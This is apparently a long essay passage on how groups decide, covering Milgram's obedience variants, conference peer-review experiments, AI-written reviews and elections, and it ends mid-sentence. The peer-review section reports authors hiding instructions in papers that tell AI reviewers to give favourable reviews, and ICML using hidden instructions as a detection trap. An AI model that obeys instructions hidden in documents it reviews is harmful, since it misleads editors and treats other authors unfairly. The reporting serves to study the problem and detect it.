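In these games, a group could raise its score without hurting anyone outside it. When the most profitable move is to take from someone else, a group that is better at finding that move may behave worse. The economists Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed experiments comparing groups with individuals and found that groups reason better but often act more selfishly. Both could have the same cause, since it takes some reasoning to see how much one can keep. People may also find it easier to be mean on behalf of colleagues than for themselves, because keeping the money can look like loyalty.

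Discussion can also strengthen a motive that members already have. In a Colorado study by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, like-minded people became more extreme in their views after discussing political questions together, probably because they heard new arguments for the side they already favored. An extreme view can be right, and a meeting of abolitionists in 1800 might have become both more extreme and more correct. But a group that started with a bad position would go through the same process and grow just as confident.

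So a committee whose members want the same wrong thing will probably pursue it more competently than any of them would alone, and they may come to want it more. Such a committee needs a member who objects, and the best-known experiments on what an objector can do are Stanley Milgram's.

### Obedience and the effect of a refusal

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as a willingness to meet a legitimate authority's demands even when they conflict with one's own values. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) set out to produce such a conflict. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, from 15 to 450 volts in 30 steps. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Of 40 participants, 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts.

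*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) makes it fairly clear that this was a value failure by the definition used here. People free to choose the voltage stopped at 82.5 volts on average, while those under orders went to 368. Forty people only heard a description of the experiment, and all of them expected that they would refuse at some point. Milgram also asked 20 students what one ought to do, and their median stopping point was 150 volts. Obedient participants often told the interviewer that it would have been better to stop, and one of them said of the shocks, "I didn't like that one bit."

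In the 1965 study, Milgram sat each participant between two fellow "teachers", who were also actors. One quit after the 150-volt shock, when the learner first protested vehemently, and took a seat across the room. The other quit after 210 volts. The experimenter told the participant to carry on alone. Only 4 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock, compared with 26 in the ordinary version without peers. By the time the second actor quit, 25 participants had stopped, compared with 8 at the same stage in the ordinary version.

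Milgram offers several explanations for the actors' influence. Some participants may not have thought of refusing until they saw it done. The actors also showed that refusing had no terrible consequences, and they stayed in the room, so participants who continued gave each shock in front of two people who disapproved. One participant who quit said he did not want to seem callous to them. Most of those who refused did not notice the influence. Of the 36, 27 said they would have stopped anyway, but only 14 of 40 had stopped without the actors.

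When the two actors obeyed instead and urged the participant to go on, 29 of 40 participants went to the end, which is not reliably different from 26. Milgram suggests that anyone the group could have swayed was already obeying the experimenter. If that is right, adding compliant members to a committee under a domineering chairman makes little difference, while adding two who refuse makes a large difference.

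Obedience can also fall when authorities disagree. In another version, one experimenter told participants to stop and another told them to continue. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that 4 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. This count comes from the second part of that version, because the first part ended at 150 volts. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, but even 42% is well below 65%.

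### Doubts about the experiments

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, most with 40 participants and some with 20, and they differed in ad hoc ways. Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2014) objects that the famous obedience rate comes from a single version. It gives that rate as 62.5%, because a closely related version had 25 obedient participants instead of 26. Haslam and colleagues found that 43.6% of 740 people obeyed across the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, so most participants refused to go that far.

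Haslam and colleagues report that historians have found troubling discrepancies between Milgram's published accounts and what happened in the laboratory, and that replications have had mixed results. The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments* adds that procedures were not standard and that some participants seem to have doubted the set-up was real. A participant who suspected that the learner was acting did not violate his values by pressing the switch.

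These doubts weaken the claim that two-thirds of people would torture a stranger on request more than they weaken comparisons between versions of the experiment, as long as suspicion was about equally common in each version. Haslam and colleagues analysed the versions together and found eight features that reliably changed how many people went to the end. These included peers who refused and experimenters who disagreed, but not peers who urged obedience. However, refusing peers and disagreeing experimenters each appear in only one version, so the combined analysis adds little independent evidence about either.

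Later researchers have tried to study obedience without Milgram's deception or his cruelty to participants. Some used a virtual learner, and others stopped at 150 volts. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a method with no cover story, in which participants give real shocks to another person who knows what is happening. The paper suggests using this method to test the influence of a supportive group, which would be a much better test of Milgram's result about dissenting peers.

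### Vetoes that members do not use

Sah and Stiglitz's rule that everyone must approve works only if a member who disapproves says so. One version of Milgram's obedience experiment tests this. Three teachers, two of them actors, each proposed a voltage, and the lowest proposal applied, so the participant could keep the shocks weak whatever the others wanted. The actors spoke first and always proposed an increase. Seven of 40 participants went to 450 volts, compared with one of 40 when participants chose the voltage alone. The numbers are small, and the combined analysis found no reliable effect of pressure to obey, so this is only a hint that people give up a veto when all their colleagues disagree with them.

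The clearest warning for institutions comes from a version of Milgram's experiment in which the participant only read out the words while an actor pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. A committee usually divides its work in the same way. One member drafts, another checks the figures and a third signs, and each may feel that someone else is responsible for the decision. Asking every member to approve the whole decision in their own name might help, though Milgram did not test that.

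These results also conflict with the usual advice to vote by secret ballot. A secret ballot protects independence, but it hides refusals from wavering colleagues, and in Milgram's experiment the refusals worked because participants saw them. One compromise is for members to write down their views privately and then reveal them all before any discussion. Their first judgments would then be independent, and doubters would learn that they are not alone before three or four colleagues have agreed and the rest go along.

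## Peer review: the conference experiments and AI-written reviews

Scientific peer review already works roughly in this order, since reviewers write their reports separately and then discuss them. It is also unusually easy to study, because some conferences publish their reviews and experiment on their own procedures. One is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning meeting. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the conference chose papers in 2021.

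That year authors submitted 9,122 papers, with their names removed, and more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers judged them. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, who each wrote a report and gave a score from 1 to 10. The authors had a week to reply before the reviewers discussed the paper. An area chair, a researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then recommended acceptance or rejection, and senior area chairs tried to keep the standard consistent across batches. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers.

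### The failures that review should catch

Reviewers look mainly for factual errors, such as a wrong proof, a missing comparison or a result that somebody else published first. Fraud is a value failure, and reviewers are badly placed to catch it because they usually haven't watched the experiments. Reviewers can also cheat. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) mentions collusion rings, in which researchers arrange to review one another's papers favourably. Partiality, such as going easy on a famous author, is probably much more common than fraud or collusion.

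*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) recounts a test of partiality in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve prestigious published papers to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in method. This looks like favouritism towards well-known authors, but a fresh set of reviewers might have rejected some of these papers under the original names too. Measuring how often that happens requires giving the same paper to two committees under the same conditions.

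### Two committees for one paper

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees separately review some of the same submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, the 2014 programme chairs, report on the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, and had both groups judge those papers. The 2021 chairs also duplicated a tenth of the papers, without telling the reviewers. In both years, NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw.

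| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| The same, if committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of all papers but disagreed on half of the accepted ones. Because most papers are rejected, two committees can agree on many rejections and still accept rather different papers. If the 2021 committees had chosen at random, the second would have rejected about 77% of the papers the first accepted, so the real committees did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

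To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in a paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they corrected for harshness, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation.

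Averaging should cancel much of that. With three reviewers, the variance of the opinion part falls to 1.27/3, or 0.42, so the average scores of two committees should correlate at about 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42) = 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee apparently had something in common that the other committee lacked, perhaps because they had influenced each other. In 2021 the correlation between committees was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so the replies and discussion barely brought the two committees closer. The committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous.

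After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews when the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real dispute, in 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. In a few more serious cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. The experiment may also have slightly distorted the decisions, because some authors put most of their effort into defending whichever copy of their paper had the better scores.

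Committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common. They were also inconsistent about ethics. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and those on the other flagged 22, again with 3 in common. Random flagging would have produced less than one shared paper on average, so the reviewers were responding to something real, but most papers flagged by one committee were not flagged by the other. The flags are the closest these experiments come to measuring how reliably reviewers notice value failures in other people's work.

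### What the disagreement implies

A single decision means rather little for an individual author. A paper that one 2021 committee rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. Employers who count papers at top conferences are partly measuring luck, and Cortes and Lawrence suggest the research community should put less weight on such papers when judging researchers.

Reviewers may still be able to recognise quality. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that the 2014 conference had rejected and found that those with higher scores later collected more citations. Among the accepted papers they found no relation between scores and citations (a correlation of 0.05). They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at ranking good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any relation harder to detect, and citations are a crude measure of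 merit. Still, the conclusion fits the committees' failure to agree on the best work.

More agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions, either. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting the references, which would agree perfectly and be wrong. They add that when reviewers will make mistakes anyway, some variation may be good, because it can keep them from rejecting the same type of paper every time. An author rejected by one conference, like a job applicant rejected by one firm, needs the next one to judge independently.

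Comparing two committees' decisions on the same papers cannot reveal a bias that both committees share, such as a preference for famous authors, because it leads them to agree. Finding such a bias requires changing what the reviewers can see.

### Hiding the authors' names

Tomkins and colleagues tested the effect of hiding authors' names at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining that had always shown them to reviewers. They randomly split the programme committee into one half that saw names and affiliations and one half that did not. Nearly every one of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each half. They used the judgements of the reviewers who saw no names to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers were more likely to favour papers from well-known people and institutions over papers of similar estimated quality.

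Reviewers who saw a famous author's name had 1.63 times the odds of giving a favourable score. The multiplier was 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have had a 20% chance of a favourable score, its chance would rise to about 29%, 28% and 34% respectively. For papers with a female author the multiplier was 0.78. That could have been chance in this experiment alone, but the organisers found a reliable effect against women when they pooled the result with earlier studies. Average scores were about the same with and without names, so showing the names mostly shifted favour from some papers to others.

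The estimate relies on a noisy measure of quality, the scores of only two reviewers per paper, which correlated at 0.38. If famous authors really do write better papers, this measure misses part of the difference, and the missing part then looks like bias. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw names bid more often for papers from top institutions, so the two groups did not review under quite the same conditions. Later evidence also suggests that reviewers favor prestigious authors. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the conference began hiding names in 2018. The study compared different years, so other changes may have affected the scores.

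A reviewer might defend the preference as a reasonable guess, since a good laboratory's results are more likely to hold up, which would make it more like a factual inference than a value failure. But most reviewers would presumably agree that the same paper should get the same verdict whoever wrote it, and would be embarrassed to learn they had acted otherwise.

Hiding names constrains reviewers without making them less impressed by fame. It is an easy constraint to apply because it works even on reviewers who don't know they are partial. It is weakest for the authors whose names most need hiding. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had published at least 100 papers. When the WSDM organisers revealed all names for the final discussion, the reviewers who had judged blind did not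 change their scores in a reliably different way from the others. There were few changes to compare, but perhaps people who have already made a judgment are less easily swayed by a name.

### Reviews that a machine wrote

A reviewer who submits a chatbot's review as their own has failed in a different way, perhaps only because of a deadline. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) used a commercial detector to estimate that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), this raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

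Two years later the share was larger. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) classified 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written and more than half as having some AI involvement. Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in the result. However, when it tested the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated. Reviews with more AI involvement tended to give higher scores. Emi argues that the scores should have been about the same if reviewers had only used AI to polish their own opinions.

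ICLR's organisers responded that reviewers could use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. A reviewer who posted false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected. Because AI detectors make mistakes, the organisers used them only to pick out reviews for area chairs to check.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted stricter rules for 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to draft the review. Authors could require Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to review under it themselves. Only 74 of the 500 past reviewers surveyed responded. Of those,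 about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission.

### Hidden instructions

AI reviewers gave authors a new way to cheat. Baumann and colleagues report that some authors have put text in their papers, invisible to human reviewers, that tells any AI reading the file to write a favourable review. Most conferences forbid this and reject papers when they find it.

ICML's organisers used the same trick to catch reviewers who used LLMs. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file to include both in the review (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases was almost certainly machine-written. A person then checked every flagged review. The organisers put the probability of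 wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

The ICML organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. For each paper submitted to ICML, one author must be nominated as a reviewer for the conference, and the organisers rejected 497 papers because the nominated reviewer had broken the rule. This also penalised co-authors, whether or not they knew about the violation. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the method only catches reviewers who give the file to a model and copy out the answer, and anyone who knew about it could avoid it.

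Some of the offenders wrote to the organisers to admit what they had done and accept the outcome, so by their own later judgment this was a value failure. For the others, the penalty works as a constraint, perhaps only until they learn to remove hidden text.

An author can also influence AI reviewers without breaking any rule. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model 60 ICLR papers, each with an AI-written review, and asked it to rewrite the papers. No person checked the rewrites or ran new experiments. The rewrites raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents a paper. Some of the gain may reflect clearer writing, but the changes were mostly stylistic, with more words such as "robust" and "consistent". The same rewriting method worked on models from two companies, whereas appealing to one human reviewer's taste does little to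 sway the next.

### Whether AI reviewers repeat one another

Several studies from 2026 found that AI reviewers agree with one another more than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, even though the models came from three different companies, while pairs of human reviewers overlapped on 3%.

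Individually, the AI reviewers did well. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. It probably helped that each model could list at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. The limit may also have pushed the models towards the same obvious points. Still, about a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human had raised, so one AI reviewer could add a good deal to a human panel, though a second would add much less.

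Overlap in what reviewers notice matters because a panel catches a flaw if any one member notices it. Three reviewers who each notice 30% of flaws together catch about 66% if they are independent, but only 30% if they always notice the same ones.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured overlap in real conference reviews, using a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. The number of distinct problems that three reviews together raised has so far fallen only modestly, from 19.9 to 19.0 per paper.

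Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so the flagged reviews do not account for all of the rise. Perhaps some reviewers use AI in ways the detector misses. The detector also flags many human reviews that a model has only polished, and Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the rise. AI models did the matching and other AI models did most of the checking, so a mistake common to all of them could have gone unnoticed.

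The best causal evidence is a randomised trial at ICML 2026, summarised by Gusev, that assigned papers and reviewers to either the ban or the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and scores and decisions hardly changed. Letting reviewers polish their prose with AI therefore seems fairly harmless. The trial is weaker evidence about reviewers who have AI do the whole review, which both policies forbade.

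### Whether the agreement tracks quality

AI reviewers may agree with each other because they are better at finding the real problems. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a criticism made by several AI reviewers is more likely to be sound than one made by a single AI reviewer. The closest studies compare scores. Baumann and colleagues found that AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. They also used scores to predict which of 8,015 ICLR papers the conference accepted. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71% of the time.

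This is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it looks. Area chairs read the human scores before deciding, so those scores influenced the decisions they were used to predict. Each paper also usually had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more scores reduces noise. The decisions are also unreliable if ICLR's committees disagree as much as those at NeurIPS.

Comparisons with human scores have a related problem. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how close a reviewer's score came to the average of the other human reviewers' scores on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer than a typical human did (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match), while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than the humans. A reviewer who always gives middling scores does well on this measure without reading anything. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*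 (2026) found that three models used a narrower part of the scale than people do, and that none reproduced the difference in human scores between ordinary accepted papers and those chosen for talks. Human committees at NeurIPS also disagreed about which accepted papers should be chosen for talks.

Like moral questions, the quality of a paper has no answer key. Individual criticisms are easier to judge, since an expert can check whether a control that a reviewer calls missing is really missing. A proper test needs data like the ratings of Kim, Yoon and colleagues.

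Until someone runs that test, it is probably safer to add one labelled AI review to the human ones, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did for its 2026 conference. In the survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), participants preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy, but complained that they were too long, misread some equations and tables, and could not tell important problems from minor ones. Chairs can discount a review they know came from a machine, but when reviewers secretly use similar models, a chair may mistake three versions of one opinion for three separate opinions. NeurIPS 2026 set up an experiment that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with free use of AI, or with AI in a fixed format. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which is which. Those ratings will show whether AI improves individual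 reviews, but someone would still have to compare the reviews of each paper to find out whether they repeat one another.

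## Elections: the wisdom of many voters against rational ignorance

Epistemic democracy is the view that elections are valuable partly because combining many people's judgments tends to produce correct decisions. A presidential election combines the judgments of millions of voters, many of whom spend only a few minutes on the choice. Critics reply that people have little reason to judge carefully when their vote almost never changes the outcome, and that counting careless judgments does not improve them.

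### Why millions of careless votes might still be right

The argument starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, which in its simplest form requires every voter to be more likely right than wrong. The theorem can still hold when voters differ a great deal, as real voters do. Braha and de Aguiar report that, when votes are independent, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right as long as the voters' average chance of being right is above one half, even if many of them do no better than a coin toss.

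When many people vote, their random errors tend to cancel out, which political scientists call the miracle of aggregation. *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's study of decades of American opinion polls, argued for a version of it. Individuals often gave uninformed and unstable answers, but the averages were fairly stable and moved sensibly with events because random errors cancelled out. Suppose 2% of voters know which of two candidates is better and the other 98% guess. On average, half the guessers, or 49% of the electorate, pick the better candidate, who wins with 51% once the informed voters are added. In a town of 1,000 voters, luck could still upset this, and the better candidate would win only about 73% of the time. With 10,000 voters it is about 98%, and with a million it is practically certain.

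Lu Hong and Scott Page added an argument from cognitive diversity in 2004. In their model, people take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. The best individual problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same points, so a random group drawn from a large pool can do better than a group of the best. The political theorist Hélène Landemore built on this in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that including everyone is the simplest way to get many ways of thinking into a decision.

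For numerical guesses the benefit of diversity is exact:

(error of the average guess)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the guesses.

If a bridge will cost 50 million and three people guess 40, 60 and 65 million, the average guess is 55 million, so its squared error is 25. This equals the average of the individual squared errors, about 142, minus the variance of the guesses, about 117. When people are wrong in different directions, their average guess is therefore good even if each guess is fairly bad.

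Hong and Page's model also assumes that everyone judges solutions by the same standard. This holds for a group looking for the shortest route, but not for voters who disagree about who should pay for the road. The theorem applies to people who share a goal but lack knowledge, so it offers a remedy for factual errors but little help with value failures.

Independence is the remaining premise, and voters who watch the same television channels do not judge independently. In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann require only that voters judge independently given the evidence they all share. A large majority then tends to reach the conclusion that an ideal reader of that evidence would reach, which is right unless the evidence misleads. Braha and de Aguiar describe a result by Pivato that a very large electorate can still find the truth if the average correlation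 between two voters shrinks as the electorate grows, as it does when people mostly influence their neighbours. A million voters in circles of ten friends who always vote alike still count as 100,000 independent voters, but a single broadcaster that influences all of them does far more damage.

### Why voters might not bother to learn

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that political ignorance can be rational. Studying the candidates takes time, and it benefits a voter only if their own vote changes the result. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Atkinson and Saproza write that voters therefore have no selfish reason to learn.

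A rough estimate shows how weak the incentive is. Suppose five million people vote, and polls predict an exact tie with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chance that one person changes the winner by switching from the worse candidate to the better one is about

0.4 / (0.03 × 5,000,000), or one in 375,000,

where 0.4 is the height of a standard bell curve at its centre. If polls instead predict a 56–44 result, the chance falls to about one in 2.8 million. A voter who would personally gain $10,000 from the better government can therefore expect less than three cents from getting the vote right in the close election, which does not pay for an evening of reading.

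The calculation is very different for a voter who cares about other people. If the better government is worth $100 to each of ten million inhabitants, the total is a billion dollars, and a one-in-375,000 chance of securing it is worth about $2,700. An unselfish voter in a close race therefore has a strong reason to study the choices. Whether ignorance is rational depends partly on the voter's values, and a voter who knows that a bad choice would hurt others but still doesn't look anything up has arguably committed a value failure as well as risked a factual error.

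The economist Bryan Caplan argues that uninformed voters' errors are not random, so they do not cancel out as the miracle of aggregation requires. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he compared how economists and the general public answered the same questions about the economy. The public was consistently more suspicious of foreign trade, immigration and labour-saving technology, and much of the gap remained after he allowed for income and ideology. Caplan attributes such errors to what he calls rational irrationality, in which people keep comforting or flattering false beliefs because voting on them does the individual almost no harm. Economists may have shared biases of their own, so the gap is not a perfect measure of the public's mistakes.

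The miracle of aggregation works only if the guessers have very little bias against the better side. In the electorate with 2% informed voters, the better side loses if fewer than 48.98% of the guessers choose it, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4898 = 0.50. If 48% of them choose it, the better side gets 49.04% of the vote, and a large electorate makes the wrong choice almost every time. In general, if a share s of voters is informed, the guessers must choose the better side at least (0.5 − s)/(1 − s) of the time.

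| Informed voters | Guessers must be right at least | Bias the electorate can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.0% | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 44.4% | 5.6 points |
| 20% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| 30% | 28.6% | 21.4 points |

The two camps disagree mostly about how many voters know enough and how strongly the others lean the wrong way. Neither is easy to measure, because measuring either one requires knowing which side was better.

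Other critics have proposed remedies. The legal scholar Ilya Somin wants smaller and more decentralised government, because someone choosing which state to live in makes a decision that counts, and so has a reason to research it. Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016), where he compares an ignorant electorate to a jury that convicts without listening to the evidence, and considers giving more votes to people who show political knowledge. This would give informed voters a larger share of the vote, but a knowledge test does not measure fairness. A well-informed group could use its extra votes against the groups that failed the test, and those groups would have less power to stop it. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

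### Sharks in New Jersey

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in or near the coastal waters of two New Jersey counties. President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in 2002 that voters in the beach counties punished him for the attacks, reducing his vote there by 3.2 percentage points. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, they put the loss in the beach communities at about ten points, a "near-earthquake" by American standards. They called this blind retrospection, in which voters punish incumbents for hardship whether or not they caused it. Somin cited the finding in support of limited government.

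Fowler and Hall (2016) reassessed the claim in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* They collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012 and compared counties with and without attacks in every presidential election of the period. They estimated that an attack lowered the president's party's vote share by 0.5 points in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. In ten versions of the analysis, six estimates were negative, four were positive, and only one was statistically significant. Ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40% of the time.

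Fowler and Hall then reexamined the New Jersey data. Achen and Bartels had left out Essex County as atypical, and putting it back hardly changed the estimated effect of the shark attacks but made it less certain. In the towns of Ocean County, the effect shrank considerably once Fowler and Hall corrected errors involving town boundaries, and they did not find it in the other beach counties. The most damaging evidence came from applying the same method to nearly 600 state elections without any shark attacks. It produced an effect at least as large as New Jersey's in 32% of them and a statistically significant one in 27%, where a sound test would give about 5%. Coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to shark attacks.

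Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed shark attacks influence elections in general. In a comment excerpted in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back* (2019), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, they explain that the 1916 attacks did serious economic damage and that people explicitly blamed the president. This is a fair answer to the long-run data, since a typical shark attack has neither feature. But it also narrows the finding, and as Fowler and Hall point out, an effect that needs such an unusual combination of circumstances reveals little about voters in general. The reply also doesn't address the results from the 600 placebo elections, which make even the original estimate hard to believe.

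Even if the shark attacks had reduced Wilson's vote, voters might have been responding sensibly, because a disaster can show them how well a government prepares and responds, as Ashworth and colleagues argue in work that Fowler and Hall cite. But if voters simply punished Wilson for their losses, the lapse was partly moral, since most people would agree on reflection that nobody should lose a job because of a shark attack.

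The reanalysis removes a famous piece of evidence for irrational voting, but it doesn't show that voters know much. It also leaves room for modest effects, because Fowler and Hall could rule out an average loss of more than 2.2 points in every version of their analysis, but a loss of more than one point only in some. A nationwide bias of just over one point would be enough to outweigh the informed voters in an electorate where they make up 2%.

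### Removing bad rulers

Karl Popper made a more modest claim for elections in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought a society should ask how to arrange its institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much harm, rather than who should rule. In his view, a democracy differs from other systems because the people can get rid of their government without bloodshed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a recent version of this argument in Big Think's *Institutions’ Role in Governing AI*, where he calls elections a self-correcting mechanism. A country can try one party's policies, decide they were a mistake, and try something else.

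Judging a government by its results requires less of voters than Condorcet's theorem does. They only have to notice afterwards that things went badly, rather than work out in advance which programme is better. Suppose voters remove a bad government at 60% of elections and a good one at 40%, and each replacement is equally likely to be good or bad. In the long run, the odds of having a good government equal the ratio of these removal rates, 60:40, so the country has a good government 60% of the time. If voters removed bad governments at 80% of elections and still removed good ones at 40%, the country would have a good government two-thirds of the time.

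If voters dismissed governments at random half the time, a bad government would have only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five successive elections, whereas a bad dictatorship can last for decades. But random dismissal would give rulers no reason to govern well. Blind retrospection, such as punishing presidents for shark attacks, would therefore be a serious problem for Popper's account too, because it makes the removal rates of good and bad governments more alike.

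Correcting errors through elections also requires things that voters cannot supply. A defeated government has to leave, which depends on courts, officials and soldiers refusing to help it stay. Voters also need honest information about how things are going, and they have to see the harm as harm. In Harari's example, the electorate admits that "we made a mistake last time", but most voters see no mistake when the government's victims are a minority they despise.

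In 1923, when the Supreme Court decided *Moore v. Dempsey*, law and intimidation kept most Black citizens in the American South from voting. The governments there faced regular elections, but the people with the strongest reason to remove them mostly could not vote.

### Whether votes correct selfish or prejudiced values

Suppose a measure would give $100 each to 60 people in a group of 100 and take $300 from each of the other 40, for a net loss of $6,000. If everyone votes for their own financial interest, the measure passes 60 to 40, and the result accurately reflects selfish preferences. If just 11 of the 60 winners vote for the common good instead, it fails 49 to 51.

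A small impartial minority decides an election when selfish interests are evenly split, but not when most of them favor the same side. The same arithmetic applies to informed voters. Voting cancels out bad motives that vary randomly among voters but preserves those they share, much as it does with false beliefs.

Elections might also reduce selfishness, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result. A person who stands to gain $100 from the measure gains, on average, about a fortieth of a cent by voting for it in the five-million-voter election, so she loses almost nothing by voting her conscience instead. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people therefore mostly vote to express what they value, and Caplan accepts evidence that self-interest predicts political opinions poorly. But a voter also loses almost nothing by supporting a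 law against people he despises, whereas a shopkeeper who turns them away loses their money. So elections probably weaken greed more than they weaken prejudice.

An ordinary election constrains a minority with bad motives and rulers who want to be re-elected. It offers little protection against a prejudice that most voters share. It is not designed to change what voters value, unlike a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens discusses a question before answering it.

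### Voting advice from chatbots

In September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that other voters use chatbots to research minor races, which get less news coverage, to compare candidates for governor and to check viral claims. Rational ignorance should be worst in the minor races, and learning takes much less effort with a chatbot. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask.

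Atkinson and Saproza tested how good such advice might be. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each person had stated a position on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. Gemini saw nothing else about them and had to name a party. Atkinson and Saproza then measured how well a party fitted a voter as

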